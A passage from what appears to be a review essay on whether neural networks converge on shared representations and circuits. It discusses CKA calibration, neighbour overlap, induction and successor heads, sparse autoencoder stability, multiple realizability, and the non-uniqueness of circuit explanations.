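CKA's chance level, by contrast, grows with layer width. Suppose two layers each have d units, all independent of one another and with variance 1. The true covariance between a unit in one layer and a unit in the other is zero, but the square of its estimate from n items averages 1/(n − 1). CKA's numerator adds up all d² of these squares, giving d²/(n − 1) on average. Its denominator is about d when there are many more items than units, so the chance level is about d/(n − 1). When d is not small compared with n, the denominator grows too, and the chance level is closer to d/(n − 1 + d). With 1,024 items, that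 is 0.16 for layers of 192 units and 0.80 for layers of 4,096. The units of real networks are correlated, which lowers these figures, but wide layers can still look similar without being related.

Depth also inflates the scores, because reporting the best match over all pairs of layers gives deeper models more chances to score high by luck.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by repeating the whole procedure, including the search for the best pair of layers, many times with shuffled captions. They set a threshold c that only about 5% of the shuffled results exceed. They then rescale each observed score s to (s − c)/(1 − c), or to zero if s is below c.

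They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using the original 1,024 images and captions. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that compares only short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the models agreed on which items were neighbours but not on how far apart they were. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on local neighbourhoods, and named this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, because two models with the same overall geometry must also have the same neighbourhoods.

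### Larger evaluation sets and better captions

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%, which may not be very local. In a small collection, two models might pick the same car as a neighbour of another car because there are no other cars to choose from. With more cars available, the vision model may pick one in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption that names the same make. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this by increasing the number of candidate neighbours from 1,024 to 15 million. The overlap between DINOv2's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

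A larger collection makes the test harder for any two models, so this fall means little without a comparison. Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection in the same way for pairs of vision models and pairs of language models. These pairs kept an overlap between 0.35 and 0.62. When they instead let k grow so that it always covered the nearest 1% of the collection, the overlap between images and text remained stable. They concluded that vision and language models share coarse categories but arrange the details differently.

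Their tests on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, complicate this conclusion. They used RSA to measure agreement between vision and language models as a percentage of the agreement between vision models. Agreement was 51–58% for all pairs of images, 77–85% for pairs within one category, and about 84% for the arrangement of the categories. By this measure, the models agree about as well on the arrangement of images within a category as on the arrangement of the categories, so their disagreement isn't only about fine detail.

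Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models to see whether the trend reported in 2024 had continued. When they measured ability by scores on reasoning and knowledge tests, agreement with DINOv2 levelled off among models stronger than the best in the original study.

Poor captions may explain part of this. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models with several sets of captions. On the Wikipedia captions, which are short and noisy, the correlation between agreement and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.46. On detailed captions written by people it was 0.66, and it was still 0.59 with those captions shortened to a tenth of their length. There was no significant correlation with scores on GSM8K, a test of mathematical word problems. So the trend holds in newer models, at least for abilities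 that depend on knowledge of the world. But the study used 1,024 items and ten neighbours, so its result does not show that the models agree on finer distinctions.

Even a good caption mentions only some of what is in a scene. Kutlu treats this as measurement noise and estimates it from several captions of the same image or video. Measured CKA is then the agreement between the models' average representations of the scenes, multiplied by a reliability factor for each modality. If that agreement is 0.5 and the text reliability is 0.6, measured CKA is only 0.3 even with perfectly reliable images. Correcting for this changed the models' ranking. A sentence encoder with 22 million parameters had higher measured CKA than every language model of 7 billion parameters in the study, but after correction on video clips, it scored lower than the Pythia language models. In the Pythia family, measured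 CKA fell as the models grew, mostly because the larger ones gave less consistent representations to different captions of the same scene. Some trends that researchers attribute to convergence, or to its absence, may therefore come from the captions.

### Which items are related, and how far apart they are

Gröger and colleagues' two main scores differ in two ways. Neighbour overlap measures local structure and depends only on which items are close, while CKA measures global geometry and also depends on how close the items are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these differences by adding a global score that does not compare distances. It builds a minimum spanning tree for each model, the set of links that joins all the items with the least total length, and counts the links that two models' trees share.

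In the same kind of comparison, across 204 pairs of models, tree overlap also rose with model size after calibration, and its rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968. You et al. then gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differed between the models. At one setting, where a 5% difference in length removes more than 99% of a link's weight, neighbour overlap fell to 5.8% of its original value and tree overlap to 5.5%. Such a severe penalty made a large fall almost inevitable. It is more informative that the upward trend with model size also flattened as they made the requirement stricter. They concluded that models converge, locally and globally, on which items are related but much less on the distances between them.

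The global half of that conclusion is doubtful. The tree must connect every item to the rest, and an item's shortest link is to its nearest neighbour, so the tree always includes that link. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that such links made up about 88% of the tree links that vision and language models shared. Tree overlap therefore mostly repeats neighbour overlap with k = 1. The models shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this sharing grows with model size.

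### Does calibration remove the global trend?

Shi and colleagues argue that the studies of 2026 seem to conflict because they apply tests of different strength. One test is stronger than a second if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. Models that agree on all distances also agree on the order of the distances, and models that agree on the order also agree on every set of neighbours. Neither implication holds in reverse. For example, squaring every distance preserves all the neighbours but changes the geometry. Huh and colleagues' idealised argument concerns agreement on all distances, the strongest of these tests, but most of their evidence comes from neighbour overlap, one of the weakest.

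The size of the collection also changes the test. With k fixed at ten, adding items brings the tenth neighbour closer, so the score compares the models over shorter distances. Shi and colleagues say this explains at least part of the fall that Koepke and colleagues found. They saw a similar fall for vision and language models when they enlarged a collection from 256 to 16,384 images, but the overlap hardly changed for pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their seed. The two groups' measurements are compatible. Vision and language models do disagree over short distances, but a fall in the score with k fixed does not show that they also disagree over longer distances.

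Their objection to Gröger and colleagues is more serious. The chance level of CKA differs between layers because it depends on each layer's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which its activity varies. Calibrating the best score over all layers subtracts roughly the highest chance level of any pair of layers, even if a different pair matched best. Suppose a small model's best score is 0.40 and the highest chance level is 0.10. The calibrated score is (0.40 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 0.33. A larger model scores 0.45, but one of its other layers has a chance level of 0.25, so its calibrated score is 0.27, lower than the small model's even though the larger model agreed more.

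Shi and colleagues looked for this effect in four families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between CKA and model size, averaged over vision models.

| Family | Parameters | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

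The trend disappeared or reversed in the three families where the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score. It remained in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster. When Shi and colleagues chose either the middle or the last layer in advance, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. For neighbour overlap, which has the same chance level in every layer, calibration barely changed the trend.

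The case has weak points. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, too few for any of their trends to be statistically significant, so the change from 0.68 to −0.85 is more useful as an example of the problem than as a measurement of it. Shi and colleagues had also predicted that calibrating each pair of layers separately before taking the maximum would not reverse the LLaMA-1 trend, but it did. The results also depend on data preparation. Huh and colleagues limited extreme activity values before comparing models, and without that step the BLOOMZ trends in the middle layer reversed for both CKA and neighbour overlap. Shi and colleagues conclude that global convergence remains an open question, and their evidence does not support a stronger conclusion.

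### From shared geometry to shared mechanisms

If the strongest form of the hypothesis is true and two models have the same geometry up to a rotation, findings about directions would carry over, but findings about single units might not, as with the rotated curve detector. Neighbour overlap is a weaker form of similarity, because two models can have all the same neighbours even when no linear map connects them.

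For a finding about a circuit to hold in another model, the two models must share more than matching directions. A vision model and a language model can both place a harbour and a lighthouse close together, but one starts from pixels and the other from pieces of words, so their first steps can't be the same. Herbst and colleagues found that the agreement between such models appears mainly in later layers, and that about 100 dimensions capture most of it, out of the 1,536 to 5,120 in the language models' layers. A circuit that worked in the remaining dimensions could differ completely between two models and hardly affect the measured agreement.

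Landau and Keren (2026) reach a similar conclusion through philosophy in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. A state that becomes active for dogs also tracks the patterns of light that dogs reflect, and perhaps horses seen in bad light. Similarity scores are not enough to determine which of these the state represents. Landau and Keren think that what a state represents depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it, so they recommend mechanistic analysis.

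Two language models could have exactly the same geometry at one layer and then use different algorithms to complete the sentence about Mary and John. No similarity score for that layer would reveal the difference.

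## The view that features and circuits recur across models

The universality hypothesis covers mechanisms as well as representations. Its strong form is that networks trained on similar tasks learn the same features and circuits. Its weak form is that they share the same principles but differ in the details, such as which components carry out the computation. Olah and colleagues proposed the hypothesis in *Zoom In* as one of three speculative claims. The other two were that features are the basic units of a network and that weights connect them into circuits.

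The idea goes back to *Convergent Learning*, which compared four image classifiers that differed only in their random seed and had accuracies within 0.2 percentage points of each other. In the first layer, the best-matched pairs of units correlated almost perfectly, while the worst-matched pairs had a correlation of only about 0.3. Small groups of units often covered the same subspace (the same set of directions in a layer's activity) in different networks, even when the individual units did not match. Researchers have since found both results in language models.

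The strength of the evidence depends on how the networks differ. A circuit that recurs in networks that differ only in their random seed may not recur in networks with different training data or architectures.

### How an induction head continues a sequence

The best-known case is the induction head, which continues patterns that have already occurred in a text. Suppose a story mentions "Captain Orlov" and later reaches the word "Captain" again. A model can predict "Orlov" even if the name never appeared in its training data. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two attention heads do this together:

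1. At "Orlov", a head in an earlier layer copies in information about the previous word. This position now carries a record that "Captain" came just before.
2. At the second "Captain", the induction head, in a later layer, searches the earlier text for a position with that record, and finds "Orlov".
3. The induction head copies the word at that position, which raises the score of "Orlov" as the next word.

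Step 2 uses a record that an earlier layer wrote, so the circuit needs at least two layers. Olsson and colleagues found the circuit in two-layer models but not in one-layer models.

The rule works for any pair of words, so they defined an induction head by its behaviour on random text. When a random sequence of tokens (words or word fragments) repeats, the head must attend to the token that followed the current one last time and raise that token's score. This test is easy to run on a large model, but it doesn't check how the head finds the right position, so a head can pass without the rest of the two-head circuit.

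Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In models of every size with more than one layer, induction heads formed early, just as the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement also came at that time. Removing the heads from small models showed that they caused much of this ability, but the evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

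*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the causal evidence somewhat. When researchers disabled all the induction heads in three models that were learning artificial sequences from context, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the one with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect.

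### Induction heads in protein models

Induction heads also appear in models trained on proteins instead of text. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and many contain a segment that occurs twice, sometimes with mutations. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) studied two transformers, ESM-3 and ESM-C, that predict a hidden amino acid from the rest of the chain. Both were right at least 99% of the time when the hidden position was in an exact repeat, and about 79% when the copies differed.

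In ESM-3, a circuit with about 17% of the components retained 85% of the model's performance on inexact repeats. Pomerants and colleagues analysed 149 attention heads that consistently appeared in this circuit. Of these, 99 attend to positions a fixed distance away and 43 favour particular amino acids. The remaining seven are induction heads, which attend to the matching position in the other copy and promote the amino acid there.

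This recurrence can't come from similar training text. It could still come from the architecture, since both protein models are transformers and attention makes it easy to match and copy. The circuits also contain parts with no counterpart in a text model, such as neurons that respond to groups of chemically similar amino acids. Unlike ESM-C, ESM-3 uses neurons sensitive to a protein's local folded structure. Pomerants and colleagues link this difference to ESM-3's training on structure and function data as well as sequences.

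### Successor heads

Successor heads are attention heads that map an item in an ordered list to the next one, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday" or "3" to "4". In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) identified them in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. They tested each head on lists such as numbers, days, months and letters, and counted it as a successor head if it favoured the next item over every other item in the list for more than half of its inputs.

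To see how such a head works, they studied one in a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activity as a few features from a large learned dictionary. They found ten features that correspond roughly to an item's position in its list, modulo 10. For example, one is active for "2", "32", "February" and "second".

The model also represents an item's position in a list largely separately from the kind of list it belongs to. Gould and colleagues fitted a linear map that splits a word's representation into these two parts. When they combined the position part of the Roman numeral "III" with the list part of "January", the result decoded to "March". The map worked for most Roman numerals up to XII, although none were used to fit it. It failed for I, V and X, which are also ordinary letters.

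Gould and colleagues describe their findings as evidence for a weak form of universality. Their tests on many models show that heads with this function recur. Most of the evidence about how these heads work comes from one model, though the researchers saw similar number representations in others.

### The same algorithm with different heads

Even within one training run, the attention heads that perform a function can change. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) traced circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. One of their four tasks was completing the sentence about Mary and John.

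They worked out how the 160-million-parameter model completes this sentence at the end of training. Induction heads detect the repeated name, John. Another group of heads passes this information on, which steers "name-mover" heads away from John and towards Mary. The name-movers copy "Mary" to the output, and other heads lower the score of "John".

Individual heads did not keep these roles. Head 6 in layer 4 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped after about 30 billion, but performance stayed stable because other heads took over. To check whether the algorithm had changed, Tigges and colleagues took each step and divided the effect of disabling the heads thought to perform it by the effect of disabling everything that could influence it. The ratios stayed fairly steady through training, generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step. They were also high in the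 larger models.

So a finding about head 6 would have stopped being true during training, but the description of the steps would have remained accurate. However, the larger models also used heads that detect duplicate tokens directly, which the 160-million-parameter model did not. In the circuit that earlier work found in GPT-2, the heads that suppress repeated names made the right answer less likely, whereas in Pythia they made it more likely.

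This is good evidence for algorithmic stability on one simple task. But all the models came from one family, with the same data and similar training, which could also explain the agreement. Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks might permit a wider range of algorithms, whereas Cao and Yamins would predict a narrower one.

### A circuit in a 70-billion-parameter model

Some behaviours appear only in large models, so there may be no small-model circuit to compare them with. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied how Chinchilla picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. The 70-billion-parameter version was right 68% of the time, while the 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about chance with four options.

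They found 45 components (32 attention heads and 13 MLP blocks) that write the answer directly to the output. Patching these components together recovered most of the model's performance. Some of the heads, called "correct letter" heads, attend to the letter beside the right answer and copy it.

Someone who knew about induction heads might have expected a different mechanism, in which the model moves each letter to the text of its answer, then attends to the correct text and copies the letter from there. Lieberum and colleagues ruled this out because the relevant heads attend to the letters themselves. A common circuit can therefore suggest a hypothesis about a new behaviour, but the hypothesis still needs testing.

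The explanation of the correct letter heads was only partly successful. The heads seemed to use a feature that represents an item's position in a list. A simplified version of the heads based on this feature worked as well as the original when the labels were A, B, C and D, but recovered only a third to a half of the effect with random letters. The study shows that researchers can use the same methods on a large model, but it doesn't test whether the circuit recurs in another model, and the explanation may still be too incomplete for that test.

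### From transformers to Mamba

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared a Mamba language model of 130 million parameters with a Pythia transformer of 160 million, both trained on the same text. Mamba has no attention heads. It reads text one token at a time and updates a running summary, called its state, at each one. Before each update, a small filter mixes the current token with the few before it.

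They trained sparse autoencoders on both models. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most closely over a million tokens. The average correlation was 0.74. As baselines, they compared the Pythia model with a second one trained from another seed, which gave 0.76, and compared two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model, which gave 0.81.

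Most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation therefore appears when only the autoencoder's seed changes. That lowers the correlation by 0.19, while changing the language model's seed lowers it by another 0.05 and changing the architecture by only 0.02 more. This is the best evidence here that features survive a change of architecture. But the closest matches were mostly simple features, such as those active for a single word or punctuation mark, which two models that read the same tokens would almost inevitably share. More complex features usually matched less well, with correlations between about 0.3 and 0.8.

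Wang and colleagues then looked for an induction circuit in Mamba by patching its activity. In their account, when the model reaches the token *after* "Orlov", the filter in layer 17 combines "Captain" and "Orlov" and writes the pair into the state. When "Captain" appears again, the model uses it to retrieve "Orlov" from the state. The algorithm is the same as in a transformer, since both models store a word together with the one before it and later use the earlier word to look up the later one.

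The difference is that a transformer stores the pair at "Orlov", while Mamba stores it one token later. Wang and colleagues call this "off by one" and do not know why it happens, given that the filter could combine the two words at "Orlov" itself. Someone who applied the transformer explanation to Mamba unchanged would patch the wrong position. The comparison of circuits was qualitative, so it does not measure how similar the two are overall.

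### Few neurons recur across seeds

If networks shared their features in the strongest sense, single neurons should match across models trained from different random seeds. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, tested this on five GPT-2 models that differed only in their seed. For each neuron in one model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the others over 100 million tokens. From each of these correlations, they subtracted the best correlation obtained after randomly rotating the other model's neurons. They counted a neuron as universal if the difference, averaged across the other models, exceeded 0.5.

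Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium (about 1.3%) passed the threshold of 0.5, compared with about 4% in GPT-2 Small. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold is arbitrary, but changing the seed is about the smallest change one can make, so larger changes would probably leave fewer matches.

The universal neurons usually had clear meanings. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, a neuron responded mainly to that letter, and other universal neurons responded to medical text or to a comma just before the current word. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that removing universal neurons significantly raises prediction error, and that more than 80% of them stay universal from one stage of training to later ones. The other neurons may also be important, and an explanation limited to universal neurons would leave out almost all of the network.

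Gurnee and colleagues found more agreement between models when they compared the roles of neurons instead of individual neurons. In all five GPT-2 Medium models, neurons that raise the probability of related words become more common after the middle layers. Near the end, neurons that lower such probabilities outnumber them. Pythia models showed largely the same pattern. This supports the weak form of the hypothesis, since the same roles appear at similar depths even though few individual neurons can be paired across models.

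### Sparse autoencoders can disagree about one model

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so they may be the wrong units to compare. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find better units. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether autoencoders find the same units each time. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same layer of the same model, with the same data in the same order, changing only the autoencoder's random seed.

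A feature counted as shared if both the direction that detects it and the direction that writes it back had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 across the two autoencoders. Only 42% of features were shared in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, and 30% in a Llama model with 8 billion, where the autoencoders' dictionary was four times as large. When nine autoencoders were trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others.

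Features without a partner were harder to explain on average than shared ones, but many had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a layer's activity, but not a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses.

These experiments make it harder to tell whether different language models have different features. If a feature found in one model is missing from another model's dictionary, the second model may lack that feature, or an autoencoder trained with a new seed might have found it. The experiments do not show that features differ between language models, because they used the same language model throughout.

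### Reproducible subspaces

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) reply that the disagreement has a pattern. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average, much more often than Paulo and Belrose found. But Gerasimov and colleagues used a smaller dictionary and compared only the decoder directions, and both choices make matches easier to find.

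The result also depends on the type of autoencoder. TopK autoencoders keep a fixed number of the most active features, JumpReLU ones learn a threshold for each feature, and the older ReLU type adds a penalty that discourages activity. With about 60 features active at a time, they compare as follows:

| Type | Variance in the layer explained | Features found in at least 95% of other runs | Features found in at most 5% |
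|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

The ReLU type is the most stable but describes the layer least accurately. Wang and colleagues used this type, which may be one reason their autoencoders agreed so well.

Gerasimov and colleagues call the features in the last column unstable. These features matter less to the model's next-word predictions. Removing them did far less harm than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The researchers chose this ratio because unstable features are rarely active. Unstable features also tend to respond to surface details such as fragments of words.

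Individual unstable features rarely reappear, but the subspace they cover does. Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen with an artificial dataset built from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. Two numbers describe any position in a plane, so many different sets of 20 directions can reproduce the same activity. Autoencoders trained with different seeds found nearly all of the other 80 features every time. Their directions for the features in the plane differed from run to run but covered a similar region.

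In GPT-2, the main directions covered by one run's unstable features also accounted well for those of another run. Some of this overlap is expected, because the unstable features cover roughly 60% of the layer's dimensions, and even a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the squared length of a typical vector. Stronger evidence comes from a classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their direction in one run, which worked almost as well on another. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature arises as in the artificial example.

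Their result concerns repeated descriptions of one model, but *Convergent Learning* had reported a similar pattern across separately trained networks. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, connect this finding with the changing heads in Pythia. They argue that in both cases an explanation can stay the same at a higher level while the individual components change. Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, compared two code models and likewise found moderate agreement on which programming constructs have dedicated circuitry, but not on which layers contain it.

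Describing networks at a higher level also makes agreement easier to find, since any two networks that perform the same task agree at the level of their outputs. As with the similarities that Cao and Yamins call functionally relevant, researchers need to choose the level before they compare the networks. The description must also be specific enough that a network could perform the task without matching it.

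## The view that one behaviour can have many mechanisms

Humans and octopuses both seem able to feel pain, although their nervous systems are very different. In 1967 the philosopher Hilary Putnam used such cases to argue against the theory that each kind of mental state is identical to one kind of brain state. If pain were a single kind of brain state, every creature capable of pain would share it, including any possible robot or alien, and Putnam thought that was almost certainly false. The rival thesis is multiple realizability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* defines as the claim that many distinct physical kinds can realize a single mental kind.

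Jerry Fodor extended the argument in 1974 to sciences such as psychology and economics, whose laws he thought nobody could restate in the terms of physics. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn later gave the example of someone in the United States who has just seen a car crash and has dialled 9 and then 1. That person will almost certainly dial another 1, however they learned the emergency number, and an account of one person's nerve and muscle activity would not capture this regularity.

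One algorithm may run on different components, as it did when the heads in Pythia changed roles, so an explanation of the algorithm could still transfer between networks. Pluralists need a stronger claim, which Putnam also later made, that two systems can share a mental state without being in the same computational state. If two networks can likewise share a behaviour without sharing an algorithm, even a high-level explanation of one may be false of the other.

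David Lewis answered Putnam by limiting each identity between a mental state and a physical state to a domain, so that pain could be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs. In the same way, an explanation might hold for all transformers trained on text and for nothing else. But Terence Horgan wrote in 1993 that, for all anyone knew, even one person's brain might realize the same mental state in several ways at once.

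### Cao's doubts about multiple realizability

Rosa Cao, one of the two proponents of the contravariance principle, thinks Putnam's bet was much weaker than it looked. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, accepts the functionalist view that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects, but argues that these causes and effects limit what can realize it. A familiar thought experiment replaces a brain's neurons one by one with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. Besides firing, real neurons respond to diffusing chemicals such as nitric oxide and alter their own future responses, and some molecules involved in their energy supply also act as signals. The more of these roles a replacement has to fill, the fewer materials could work. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, several other philosophers have questioned how widespread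 multiple realizability is.

Cao's argument concerns whole minds. Cao is agnostic, or even optimistic, about whether very specific capacities tested under restrictive conditions have multiple realizations, because fewer functional properties matter. Circuit researchers usually study narrow behaviours of this kind, such as completing the sentence about Mary and John. But a language model uses the same weights for many other behaviours, which may constrain it more than the single behaviour would.

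### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Machine-learning researchers call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested for this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* by retraining models with small changes, such as a new random seed, and comparing them on unfamiliar inputs.

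In one experiment, 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed averaged 75.9% accuracy on standard test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. A network's score on the standard images was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated ones. Even on the standard images, two of these networks gave different answers about 16% of the time.

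Ten models that detect eye disease from photographs of the retina also varied more in performance on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a more familiar failure, in which relying on a misleading cue improves performance on the training data. In that case, identically trained models should all fail in the same way. If they fail in different ways, the data were consistent with more than one solution, and the random seed determined which one each model learned.

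But these experiments measured only behaviour, and two networks could run the same algorithm with slightly different thresholds and still disagree about a blurred photograph. The result also fits the contravariance principle, since adding pixelated images to the task would make it harder and rule out many of the 50 networks. Still, the result does show that equal test scores are weak evidence that two networks work in the same way.

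### Recurrent networks that keep time in different ways

More direct evidence comes from recurrent networks, whose activity at each step depends on the current input and on their own previous activity. In *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) trained 400 networks of 20 to 50 units on each of three tasks from neuroscience. In one task, two pulses arrive 20 to 50 time steps apart, and the network must then wait for the same interval before producing a pulse.

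Networks with identical settings did this in different ways. In one, activity follows one path after the first pulse and a separate path after the second. In another, activity follows a single path for both intervals, and that path ends in an output pulse. The second input pulse moves the activity back to an earlier point, from which the rest of the path takes the right amount of time.

The two networks perform equally well on the intervals used in training. Turner and colleagues told them apart by delaying the second pulse for longer than in training. The single-path network then produced its output before the second pulse arrived, because its activity was already moving toward that output. The other network's activity went round in a cycle.

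To compare all 400 networks, they reduced each one to a graph whose nodes are groups of states with the same output, past and future. Only a few graphs appeared, and four of them covered 93% of the networks. The solutions therefore vary within limits, and which ones appear also depends on the architecture. One type of solution that never occurred in the 400 standard networks was the most common type in gated recurrent units (GRUs), a design with extra controls on what the network retains.

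Another task, context-dependent integration, produced far less variety. Turner and colleagues don't know why tasks differ, but they suggest that a task may allow more solutions if it requires an informative output only once, at the end. They had no firm expectation about how a task's complexity would affect variety, since a complex task may permit more algorithms but also imposes more constraints.

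### Solutions that ordinary training misses

In context-dependent integration, a network receives two noisy signals and a cue, and must keep a running total of whichever signal the cue selects. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 40 networks on this task, varying the random seed and the scale of the starting weights. All 40 stored the total as a position along a line of nearly stationary states, with one line for each cue. A linear map could predict any one network's activity almost perfectly from another's.

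Qian and Pehlevan then trained a new network with a penalty for resembling an old one. It minimises

L′ = L + λS

where L is the error on the task, S measures how well a linear map predicts the old network's activity from the new one's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They left out of S the part of the activity that drives the output, because any two successful networks must agree on that. The direction of prediction matters too. If they had penalised prediction of the new network from the old one, the new network could have contained a copy of the old solution along with a lot of irrelevant activity. They repeated the procedure to get a third network that differed from both.

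On all three tasks, the penalised networks relied on oscillations instead of stationary states. In one task, for example, a network must remember an angle. The standard networks store it as a fixed position on a ring. In the first alternative network, the activity keeps rotating during the delay, and the direction that encodes the angle rotates with it.

Some alternatives generalised better than the standard networks. When the input was noisy and the delay long, the first alternative remembered the angle more accurately, but it did worse when the delay was short. One of the alternatives for context-dependent integration was moderately better under heavy noise. However, the standard networks usually did better in the conditions used for training, so a stricter accuracy requirement might exclude the alternatives. Qian and Pehlevan tested only two alternative networks per task.

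Even so, networks with very different dynamics can perform the task nearly as well, so the task did not require the agreement among the 40 standard networks. Much of that agreement came from the tendency of training to produce simple solutions, which Huh and colleagues also list as a cause of convergence.

### Many explanations of a single network

The experiments so far assume that each network has one correct explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the usual standards of interpretability research guarantee a single explanation. They call an explanation identifiable, a term from statistics, if it is the only one that meets those standards.

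Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough for a computer to check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that still gave the right answer every time when the rest of the network was removed. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to interpret every unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with the unit's activity. There were an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

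They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching for units that carry out the steps. They tested each assignment of steps to units with a form of activation patching, in which the output had to change exactly as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms had assignments that passed perfectly, 159 in total.

Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations per network from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. A search of only the last few layers of a larger network, which distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, found 3,209 valid circuits.

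One worked example shows that much of the ambiguity comes from having to choose when a unit counts as on. The network has 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations, and Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit. One of its units is most active when both inputs are off, less active when one is on, and least active when both are on. To interpret the unit as a logic gate, a researcher has to choose a cut-off between two of these levels. The unit computes "neither input is on" if the cut-off is high and "the inputs are not both on" if it is low, and both descriptions are accurate. Some of the other interpretations differ only in how a gate would respond to a combination of signals that never occurs in normal operation.

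These counts therefore exaggerate the number of different mechanisms. But they do show that the standard tests can't single out one description, even for a network with only a few units. Two researchers could analyse exact copies of one network and report different explanations, so a difference between the circuits reported for two models is weak evidence that the models work differently.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in language models. They extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five Pythia models. The circuits varied with the prompts and between repeated runs on the same type of prompt, but they generally also worked on prompts from the other sets. In all but the smallest model, a core that most prompt sets shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Finding different circuits therefore does not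 necessarily mean that a model uses different mechanisms. The same tests did detect a difference in small transformers that used separate components for two rules.

Méloux and colleagues consider several responses. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. Researchers could use stricter tests that require an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. Or they could accept any explanation that lets them predict and control the network. That may be enough for work on one model, but if a description fits one network only because of a lucky choice of interpretation, there is no particular reason to expect it to fit another.

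### The same picture from two networks

D'Amour and colleagues, and Turner and colleagues, compared networks that behaved differently on unusual inputs. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two networks that give effectively the same output for every input. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so running it on all the pixels draws a single picture, in this case a skull. Plotting a hidden unit's activity at every pixel also produces a picture.

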